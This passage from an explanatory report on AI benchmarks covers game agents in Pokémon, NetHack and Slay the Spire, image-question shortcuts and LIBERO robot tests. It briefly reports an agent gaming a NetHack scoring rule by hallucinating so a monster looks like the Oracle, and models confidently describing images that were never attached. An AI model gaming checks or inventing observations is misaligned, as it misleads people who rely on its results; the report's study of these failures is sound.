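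Cost can also show whether an aid is worth having. In *Continual Harness*, Gemini Pro played Emerald with a text map but no ready-made helpers, and reached 98% of 31 milestones for $215. When it could also write and revise its own helpers, it typically reached all 31 for $130. The much weaker Flash-Lite got worse when allowed to do the same, falling from 20% of milestones to 13% or less. Developers can also remove aids one at a time, as Zhang did when he replaced his hand-made helpers with general tools.

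Contests between agents have no fixed level of skill to reach, because the opponents can keep improving. In the battle track of the PokéAgent Challenge, programs trained specifically for Pokémon battles were competitive with top human players and much better than the language models.

Altered games address the problem of guides more directly. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests randomisers, programs that change details such as the player's first Pokémon. Hu proposes changing the map itself, so that a remembered route leads the wrong way. Ashok and colleagues went further by choosing fan-made games with new regions and stories. Their agent reached none of the ten milestones in either Brown or Prism, but they did not test the strongest models of 2026 on these games. Fan-made games may also attract guides once they become popular. This is less of a problem in games such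 as NetHack, which generate a new world for each playthrough.

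## NetHack and Slay the Spire, games that change with every play

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, and Slay the Spire changes the cards, enemies and rewards. Memorising a route therefore doesn't help in the next game, although general advice from players' guides still applies. No AI agent came close to winning NetHack in the main contest of 2021, but GPT-6 Astra won a game in September 2026. In Slay the Spire, the leading language models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest.

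### Seeds and guides

Such games get their variety from a seed, a number from which the program calculates all its "random" results. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaDefect*, a paper on the sequel to Slay the Spire, that with a fixed seed the same actions always have the same results. A test that reuses one seed therefore has the weakness that the Brute exploited in Atari games. *Orak* (2025), a collection of video-game tests for language models, used a single seed for all its Slay the Spire runs to make them reproducible. This made the runs easier to compare but also let developers tune an agent to that one game.

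Hiding the seed matters as well as changing it, because an agent that can predict the game's random numbers can work out what is behind a door before opening it. In 2019, a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won NetHack by predicting those numbers (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*).

A model still knows what it has read about a game when the seeds are fresh and hidden. But in NetHack, knowing the advice is very different from following it. Kenny (2026) observes in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that a model can explain well how to manage an inventory or handle a particular monster, then fail to do so in play.

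### One life in an unfamiliar dungeon

NetHack dates from 1987 and draws its dungeon with text characters. The player has to find the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom, carry it back to the surface, and then cross several more worlds to offer it at the right altar. Players call this ascending. If the character dies, the game ends and the next one starts in a different dungeon. The game explains so little that, according to Ryan and colleagues, serious players commonly read its source code to learn how to win.

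*Dungeons and Data* (2022) notes that people can take years to win NetHack even once, and that many rely on the NetHack Wiki. According to the same paper, a game is ten to a hundred times as long as one of StarCraft II. A careless move can waste many hours of good play, which rarely happens in Pokémon.

In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) released software that connects AI agents to NetHack. They wanted a test complex enough to occupy researchers for a long time but fast enough for agents to practise a great deal. Their own learning agents managed only the early stages.

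In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, entrants could either train an agent or write a bot by hand. The hand-written bots won clearly, with a median game score more than four times that of the neural agents, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). The winning bot, AutoAscend, chose among strategies its makers had written. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that no entrant came close to winning the game itself.

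Agent57 had passed the human score in every game of the standard Atari test the year before. NetHack is much harder for learning agents because rewards are rare and a fatal mistake may come thousands of moves before the death it causes. A programmer who has read the game's wiki can instead write a rule that a starving character should eat.

An agent can exploit a flaw in a test's scoring rule even if every game has a new dungeon. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent stayed on the first level and hunted a monster called the yellow mold, which led to its character hallucinating. Hallucination changes how other creatures look, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. This trick works in any dungeon with a yellow mold near the start, so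 generating a new dungeon would not have exposed it.

### BALROG's progress score

Nearly every agent would have scored zero on NetHack if only victories counted, so *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, introduced a score for partial progress. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the deepest dungeon level reached, out of 50, and the highest experience level, out of 30. When BALROG came out, every model was very far from solving NetHack, and models did worse when they received images as well as text.

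*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) gives later progress scores for 14 models. The best-known of them, GPT-5, played 32 games with single key presses and 32 with ready-made skills, which are short programs that carry out several moves at once:

| GPT-5's actions | Progress | Average dungeon level | Games that reached level 4 | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single key presses | 1.78% | 1.5 | 3% | $50.41 |
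| Ready-made skills | 4.64% | 5.7 | 84% | $6.44 |

The skills made GPT-5 far better and about eight times cheaper, because it no longer had to reason through every step. GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable model, scored 2.88% with skills, higher than GPT-5 without them. Progress scores in NetHack, like other results, therefore depend heavily on the harness.

The scale also gives disproportionately little credit for the first levels, which seems sensible because they are easier. Level 5.7 is more than a tenth of the way down a 50-level dungeon, but it earned less than 5%. Depth is still an imperfect sign of skill, because an agent can hurry downstairs with a character too weak to survive there.

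### The first language model to win

GPT-5's scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. On 21 September, GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack on a public server after 37,140 turns. Kenny, who ran the experiment, believes that no language model had done this before. Kenny spent part of the year building harnesses for weaker models, but Astra wrote its own without human help. Its harness kept notes in files and used small programs for tedious actions. The model could also consult outside material, including the game's source code.

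Astra won NetHack on its third attempt. With one win in three tries, the Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 6% to 79%, so language models can win the game, but it may still be far from saturated. Astra also played a dwarven Valkyrie, which Ryan and colleagues list among the roles suited to beginners. They describe the wins by bots and AI agents up to then as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons.

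Ryan and colleagues work for Antithesis, a company that makes software-testing tools, and their own system wins much more often. It finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. But it avoids the permanent death that makes NetHack hard for other players, because it explores many possible continuations of the same game and a death ends only one branch of the search. The result shows that a player who can go back and try again can win most dungeons quickly.

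### Slay the Spire and SpireClimb

In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower in three acts, each ending in a boss fight. The player starts with a small, weak deck of cards, draws a few each turn, and uses limited energy to play them. After most fights, the player may add one of several cards to the deck. Enemies show what they will do next turn, but the order of the draw pile and the upcoming fights are hidden. The sequel has much the same structure, and Chen and colleagues count about 800 decisions in a typical run of it with one of the characters.

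In Slay the Spire, taking a card that helps now can lose the game later. Each added card makes the others less likely to be drawn. A particular card appears in a five-card opening hand 25% of the time with a 20-card deck, but only 17% of the time with a 30-card deck. Chen and colleagues explain that the final bosses require a deck whose damage keeps growing during the fight, which is often not the deck that does well early on. An agent may not see that it made a mistake until hundreds of decisions later.

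Ou and Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, introduced Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb in October 2026. The models play the ordinary game by looking at the screen and clicking, without help during the run. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the results for language models and the estimates for top players:

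| Player | Original, base difficulty | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 20% | – |
| Top human players | – | about 85% | about 95% |

The other models won almost no games at the original's hardest setting. Epoch AI added the sequel, released in 2026, because the original is nearly ten years old and models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so Astra's higher win rate there does not mean it plays the sequel better. But a model that depended entirely on advice from its training data would probably have done much worse than 35% in a game with so few guides.

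Caution may explain some of the losses. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) reports on a study in which recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, played Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty and struggled late in a run because they had played too safely. This fits the game's structure, where the choices that best protect a player in the first act can leave the deck too weak for the last.

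The best programs trained only for these games do far better. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes one that won 90 of 100 runs at the original's hardest setting without seeing the seed, after practising on 13.8 million games. Chen and colleagues' AlphaDefect wins 68% to 80% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, depending on the character, when it can search ahead in the most difficult fights. It trained on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character, equivalent to millions of complete runs. Chen and colleagues report that other programs trained for the sequel win only about 8% to 14% of runs at that setting, less than half of Astra's 35%. Still, AI can play these games well with the right training, so the low scores in SpireClimb apply only to general-purpose models without such training.

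### Why a ladder of difficulty helps

The sequel has ten difficulty levels, called Ascensions, above the basic game, and each adds a handicap to those below it. When scores at one level approach 100%, a benchmark designer can therefore make the test harder by moving up a level, without changing the rules, the screen or the harness. The game's developers can also add harder settings, as they did in a late 2026 version with a mode that puts further handicaps on top of Ascension 10.

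Suppose two systems each play 100 games at an easy and a hard setting. System A wins 95 easy games and 5 hard ones, and system B wins 97 and 20. The standard error of the difference between two win rates, p and q, over n games each is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

| Setting | A | B | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 2 points | 2.8 points | 0.7 |
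| Hard | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 |

A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap at the easy setting is well below that, so A may be just as good as B there, but the gap at the hard setting is well above it. The Wilson intervals mostly overlap at the easy setting (89% to 98% for A, 92% to 99% for B) and don't overlap at the hard setting (2% to 11% for A, 13% to 29% for B).

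By the same criteria as in the Keyhouse example, telling the two systems apart would take about 1,500 games per system at the easy setting, compared with about 75 at the hard setting.

The hardest setting is not always the best choice, because no setting can rank models that win almost none or nearly all of their games on it. Each setting has its own curve relating ability to score, and it separates models well only where that curve is steep. A model that wins 90% of games on the easiest setting and none on the hardest is best tested on a setting in between.

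### Luck, cost and the screen

A good player can lose to a bad draw, so benchmarks built on these games need many runs. The top two models in SpireClimb scored 20% and 17%, and it would take about 2,600 runs each to tell those rates apart reliably. Chen and colleagues mention another agent, a language model given extensive knowledge of the sequel, that won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty. Its true win rate could be anything from about 31% to 83%.

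Testing two systems on the same seeds removes some of the luck, since neither gets an easier set of games. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) did this with two specialised programs at the sequel's hardest setting. On the same 400 seeds with one character, the first program won 67 games and the second won 53. The first won 44 games that the second lost, and lost 30 that the second won. If the programs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

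Hundreds of runs are affordable with a small specialised program but not with a large language model. In the same paper, the researchers planned 25 games with GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 2.2 hours each. Because of the cost, they switched to a sequential test before any game had ended. After each game, they compare how probable the results so far would be at a true win rate of 34.7% and at one of 10%. A win multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 0.347/0.10 = 3.47, and a loss multiplies it by 0.653/0.90 = 0.73. With an error rate of 5% in each direction, they can stop when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. Three straight wins or ten straight losses at the start are enough. The test needs fewer games, but it only establishes which of the two chosen rates fits better, so the actual win rate remains uncertain.

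The human scores are also an uncertain baseline. At the sequel's hardest setting, people of all skill levels won 11% to 20% of the runs they uploaded to a community site, according to Chen and colleagues. Astra's 35% is well above that but far below the 95% of top players. However, people who upload their runs may not be typical, and the game changed between the versions that Astra and these players used. *AgenticSTS* (2026), another test of language models on the sequel, uses such outside figures only as a rough guide to difficulty, not as a matched human baseline.

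Many tests also replace the screen with text. In *Orak*, the model received written descriptions of its cards and opponents, and a simple program chose the route through the tower. This is cheaper and isolates the card play, but a high score would not show that the model could play the game as people do. SpireClimb keeps the screen, which can make it hard to tell bad decisions from bad clicks. But Astra reads the same kind of screen at both settings on the difficulty ladder and wins 98% of its games at the easier one, so most of its losses at the harder one are probably due to its strategy.

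## Questions about images and video

Models can often answer a question about a picture without seeing it. On several popular tests of image understanding, leading models of 2025 kept most of their score when researchers left the images out. Other researchers have built tests in which the text reveals little about the answer and people find the pictures easy. The best score on BabyVision, one of these tests, rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to 90.5% in July.

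### Scoring a model without the image

When asked the colour of a banana in a bowl, a model can give a good answer, "yellow", without seeing the picture. To measure how much of a score comes from answers like this, researchers use a blind baseline, in which they remove the images, ask the same questions and score the model again.

Suppose each question on a test has four options, so random guessing gets 25%. A model scores 55% without the images and 75% with them, which is 30 and 50 points above chance. Only 20 of the 50 points, or 40% of the gain over chance, needed the images.

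The same figures give a rough estimate of how well the model interprets images, assuming that it either works out an answer or guesses at random. Without images, it works out 120 answers and guesses 45 of the other 180 correctly, for a total of 165, or 55%. With images, it works out 200 and guesses 25 of the other 100 correctly, for a total of 225, or 75%. The images therefore let it answer 80 (44%) of the 180 questions it couldn't work out from the text. It may interpret images better than that, because it may also be able to find in them the answers it could work out from the text, but the blind baseline can't measure this.

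### Learning VSI-Bench's answers from the text

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with 5,130 questions about videos of indoor spaces. A model may have to count the chairs, estimate the size of the room or list objects in the order they appear. The test looks sound when judged by an ordinary blind baseline, because Qwen2-7B, a small language model that cannot process images, scores only 24.7 out of 100.

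In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to do much better without the videos. They divided the questions into five parts, trained Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each part as the test, so the model never trained on a question before answering it. Its score rose to 42.7. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.

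Some of the patterns are simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2, and dishwashers are all about the same size. In CV-Bench, another test built from question templates, a book is the closer of the two objects in 60 of the 64 questions that include one, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42.

Developers don't normally have the test answers, but they can generate similar questions for training. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that they made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. They then tested it on the original benchmark and on a cleaned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased:

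| Test and model | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Cleaned, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Cleaned, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the original test, training raised the model's score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so the model had mostly learned which answers are common. Someone who saw only the scores with video might have concluded that it had become much better at understanding space.

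To make the cleaned version, the researchers wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 questions with predictable answers, 54% of the total. One filter removed questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their category. The trained model's blind score fell by 12.7 points and its score with video fell by 8.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap between the two scores at 12.4 points on average, so the filters found questions that depended less on the video.

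The cleaned test still has shortcuts, since training raised the blind score on it by almost 12 points. The filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so a model's scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Brown and colleagues released the cleaned version as a separate test.

Training a model on the test questions without the images can also miss an important kind of shortcut, the use of general knowledge. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, this training added nothing to Qwen2-7B's score. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge. Designers need to test a strong model without images to find such questions, and also to train a model on the questions alone to find patterns like those in VSI-Bench.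 Similar shortcuts exist in robot tests such as LIBERO, where a policy can repeat familiar movements while ignoring the instruction.

### Describing images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They made up licence plates and expiry dates. When asked to interpret missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases more often than it reported a normal result.

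The researchers also gave four models the questions from six popular benchmarks, again without images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores. This share is the score without images divided by the score with them, so the model in the example above would have kept 55/75, or 73%. It overstates how much the models worked out from the text, because it includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and a coin toss would get about half of them right.

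The wording of a blind test also affects the score. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it scored higher without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. Designers who screen questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some that it can answer without the image.

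The most extreme result came from a language model with 3 billion parameters that could not process images. The team trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the hidden test questions, it outscored all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test.

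Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without seeing the image. When they compared three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

That drop exaggerates the problem, because the procedure also removes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently on a five-option question, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one is right, so the procedure would discard about half of even a test whose questions all require the image. All three models also answered the remaining questions wrongly without the image. A model that tends to give the same answer with the image will fail most of them, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and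 colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning.

None of these experiments shows that the models can't see. A model may ignore an image when the text is enough and use it when the text is not. Its explanation doesn't show whether it used the image, because descriptions of missing images read like descriptions of real ones. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looked for signs of image use in a model's internal activity, but still had to label each answer by comparing it with the one the model gave without the image.

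### ZeroBench, BabyVision and ClockBench

Three newer tests ask about details that a model can hardly guess from the question:

| Test | Human score | Best model at first | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench | – | Near zero (2025) | 23% without Python, 46% with it (July 2026) |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7% (January 2026) | 90.5% with Python (July 2026) |
| ClockBench | 89.1% | 13.3% (2025) | 39.4% (May 2026) |

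ZeroBench has 100 questions that its designers made too hard for any model of early 2025. Each takes several steps of looking and reasoning, and the final answer has to match the correct answer exactly. The designers also split the questions into easier subquestions to tell the models apart.

The July scores come from a table in the news site ProPakistani's report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 shared the lead without tools, and Claude Fable 5 led when the models could run Python programs. A question counts as solved if any of five attempts is right. If Claude Fable 5 had the same chance on every question, a score of 46% would mean about 12% per attempt. Its true average is probably higher, since some questions are easier for it than others, but ZeroBench was still far from saturated in July.

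For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pictures that young children can understand. They started with about 100 examples based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar images. Two experts had to agree on each answer. To answer the final 388 questions, models must spot small differences, follow tangled lines, imagine objects from another side or continue a pattern. About two thirds have no answer options, so guessing is much less useful.

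Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The models did much worse on some tasks than on others. When counting blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack, the best model scored 20.5%, while the adults got every answer right.

Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also answered 20 of the questions. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. This comparison is much less precise than the one with adults, because a gap of 20 points on 20 questions is a difference of four questions. The children also all came from a single school population.

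By July, according to ProPakistani's table, Claude Fable 5 had reached 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. These models could use Python, whereas models in the January test received only the picture and a short prompt, so the tools may explain part of the rise. The top two scores differ by about six questions, which could easily be chance. The best model was less than four points behind the adults, so the benchmark had come close to saturation within about six months of its release.

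Reading a clock is an even simpler task, and specialised programs could do it by 2021. That year, *It's About Time* presented a model that read clocks in ordinary photographs, including some at an angle or in low resolution. General-purpose models were much worse. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven of them on simple clocks set to whole hours. All seven misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, while only one misread 12:00.

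ClockBench came out later in 2025. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the full set of clocks is private, with a small public sample for developers. People read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly.

The leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* later listed people at 90.7% and Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct at 39.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had risen to 18.9%, so the test or its scoring must have changed, and better models explain only part of the rise from 13.3% to 39.4%. The top models on that list all date from 2025. Progress on ClockBench may look slow partly because the list has no scores for the models that did well on BabyVision.

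### Why models misread pictures

A model may fail such a question because it never received the detail it needed. Before a language model can use a picture, an encoder divides it into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, lists of numbers that take the place of words. If several thin lines fall within one token, the encoder may blur them together.

Another explanation is that models rely too much on language. Chen and colleagues believe that models translate shapes into words, which are too imprecise for tasks such as following one curve through a tangle. When Gemini 3 Pro had to follow lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins, it described a route for each piece, but it switched lines at a crossing and mixed up two of the bins.

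The clock scores fit this explanation. On ClockBench, the version of Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length in words scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But the effect doesn't hold for every visual task. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of the same Qwen model scored slightly higher than the direct one, at 22.2% compared with 19.5%.

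Chen and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they can draw their answers. They gave 280 adapted questions to image generators, which could trace a path or circle a difference. The best generator solved 18.3% of the questions but none of the mazes. These results are not directly comparable with the main test, which used different models and a different set of questions. Still, they don't suggest that having to answer in words was the main obstacle.

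Clocks may also be hard because training data contains few of them set to different times, as Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. After they trained GPT-4.1 on more examples, it had difficulty with altered clocks, which suggested that it had partly learned the look of the training clocks. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touched the labels, but often failed when it stopped short and they had to extend the line. This makes the short hour hand harder for them to read than the minute hand.

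Finally, models may lack a way to look more closely at an image. On ZeroBench, access to Python roughly doubled the scores of all five models in ProPakistani's table. On MMMU-Pro, which models can largely answer without images, it added only 1.6 to 5.3 points. A model can use Python to crop and enlarge part of a picture, but also to measure distances or do arithmetic, so the ZeroBench result doesn't prove that zooming raised the scores.

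### Telling the explanations apart

The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) separates several of these causes experimentally in one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. To check what the encoder loses, the researchers first showed it pairs of finely striped patterns in which the dark and light stripes had swapped places. The two patterns were clearly different at the first stage of encoding but almost identical in the final visual tokens. Reasoning cannot recover a difference that the language part of the model never receives. Enlarging the picture can help, because it spreads each stripe over more tokens.

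The next experiment tested whether the model uses the detail that does get through. The researchers drew strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten visual tokens. They trained a simple statistical classifier to read the number of objects from the tokens, then gave the same test strips to the full model:

| Objects per token | Classifier | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one | 100% | 93% to 100% |
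| Exactly one | 100% | 27% |
| More than one | 100% | 0% |

The encoder had kept enough information to identify every count, so the full model's errors on crowded strips came from a later stage. However, the classifier had an easier task, because it only had to choose among seven possible counts and had trained on 45 strips of each. It may have learned to tell from the tokens how crowded a strip was, without counting anything.

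The third experiment tested zooming on 50 BabyVision pictures, where the model had to relate an enlarged detail to the whole scene. It succeeded 72% of the time at every level of enlargement when it saw the detail and the full picture together, but only 40% to 58% of the time when it saw the detail alone. A model that uses a cropping tool to see a detail more clearly can therefore still fail to place it in the scene.

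The team used these findings to build a harness that needs no extra training. It enlarges finely detailed pictures before encoding them and shows the full picture again beside the crop whenever the model zooms in. Across 29 benchmarks, the four models tested averaged 72.1% without tools, 73.7% with an ordinary cropping tool and 75.9% with the whole harness. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, enlarging the pictures without any cropping added 2.8 points, while the ordinary cropping tool alone added 2.0. This supports the idea that the loss of detail and the lack of tools are partly separate problems, although the average gains are modest.

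Tools generally do not make up for weak visual skills. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image-inspection tools for 161 tasks about scientific images, and ran each task three times. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 tasks right on all three tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often. Models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length.

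## LIBERO, a saturated test of simulated robot arms

In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm must complete short household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best policies succeed in almost 99% of attempts, so the benchmark no longer ranks them reliably. But one model that scores 96.9% on the standard version succeeds only about a quarter of the time when researchers move the objects. Researchers have since built several harder versions of LIBERO to find out what the high scores mean.

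### From lifelong learning to a general ranking

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with instructions such as "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The policy controlling the arm receives camera images, the written instruction and the arm's joint positions. It succeeds if certain conditions hold in the simulator at the end, such as the bowl being in the drawer. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm. Policies learn to imitate these demonstrations by predicting each recorded movement from what the robot observed at that moment.

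Most later papers use only 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location. In the Object suite, the robot has to pick up a different object in each task. In the Goal suite, the objects and layout stay the same and only the instruction changes. Tasks in the Long suite have more steps.

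Liu and colleagues studied lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier demonstrations. They measured how quickly it learned each new task and how much it forgot of the old ones. Testing the robot on the tasks it had trained on suited this purpose. They also trained policies on all tasks at once, but only to estimate an upper bound on the lifelong learners' performance.

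Later researchers made this upper bound the main test. They train a vision-language-action model on the demonstrations for one whole suite or all four, then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *LIBERO-PRO* that nearly all recent papers on such models report a LIBERO score.

### Scores near the ceiling

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, scored 76.5% on the four suites. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, reached about 94% later that year, and its successor π0.5 reached 96.9% in 2025. Huang, Zhang and Xie (2026), in *PREM*, added a visual memory to π0.5 and raised its score to 98.7%. The table converts their results into failures, assuming the usual 500 attempts per suite:

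| Suite | π0.5 | PREM | Failures of π0.5 | Failures of PREM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.2% | 6 | 4 |
| Object | 98.2% | 99.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Goal | 98.0% | 99.4% | 10 | 3 |
| Long | 92.4% | 97.2% | 38 | 14 |
| All four | 96.9% | 98.7% | 63 | 26 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the Long suite. Spatial and Object each improved by less than one percentage point. *LatBot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result for another model, which scored 98.0%. The model beat π0.5 by three points on Long but by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on each of the other suites.

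The four best models in Huang and colleagues' comparison scored between 98.1% and 98.8%. With 2,000 attempts per model, even the 0.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.4 points. LIBERO is therefore saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition.

Repeating a test can also change a score by more than these gaps. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-ran five published models on the standard tasks. Four scores changed by less than half a point, but π0 fell from 94.15% to 92.35%, a drop as large as PREM's gain over π0.5.

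The 90 tasks that most papers leave out may have had more room for improvement. *Flowing With Purpose* (Machado, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) raised a small policy's score on them by 10.4 points, so the starting version must have scored 89.6% or less.

### Training scenes that match the test

A LIBERO test uses the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the demonstrations. Only the objects' starting positions vary, and Zhou and colleagues describe these variations as too small to see.

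This allows the same kind of shortcut as in Keyhouse, where a policy could head for the room that usually contains the key. A policy that always reaches for the bowl's usual spot can pass the standard test even if it can't locate bowls, but it will fail if someone moves the bowl 20 centimetres.

### What happens when the scene changes

In 2025, two groups released tests that alter LIBERO's tasks. LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance or position of objects, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of the standard tasks, which change the camera view, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the wording or the layout of objects, or add noise to the images.

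Huang and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeds in only 25.7% of attempts when objects move in LIBERO-PRO. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, and that π0.5 did so at roughly 0.4 units.

The next table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus for models trained only on the standard demonstrations. The figures for π0 and π0.5 come from *DeepInsight II*, and those for ABot-M0, a newer model, come from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

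| What changes | π0 | π0.5 | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 92.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 7.5% | 74.0% | 60.8% |
| Camera view | 17.0% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| Layout of objects | 73.3% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 64.9% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Image noise | 18.7% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Background | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 86.9% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
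| All 10,030 variants | 46.8% | 84.3% | 80.0% |

Each model tried every variant once, and each kind of change has more than 1,000 variants, so chance can't explain the large gaps between rows. But the changes are not equally severe. Some camera variants double the distance to the scene or move the camera to a very different angle, while a new lighting direction leaves every object where it was in the image. So the table doesn't prove that lighting is always easier to handle than a new viewpoint.

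A changed viewpoint is hard for a policy that has learned to link places in the image to movements, because the same bowl now appears somewhere else in it. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. In tests by Fei and colleagues with changed viewpoints, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one.

π0.5 does much better with changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus (86.7%) than with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO (25.7%). Some of the LIBERO-Plus layouts only add extra objects, which several models handled well. The others move the target but preserve its important relations to its neighbours. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness VLA*, describe the LIBERO-PRO test as swapping positions, so a robot that reaches for the usual spot may find the wrong object there. A single figure for "robustness to position" would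 hide this difference.

Most of these tests change one thing at a time. If two changes have independent effects, and one leaves 80% of a policy's successes while the other leaves 70%, both together should leave 56%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, 2,000 times each, and it consistently did worse than it would if the effects were independent. Scores for single changes may therefore overstate how well a policy would do in a new room, where the light, viewpoint and layout all differ at once.

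### Did the policies memorise movements?

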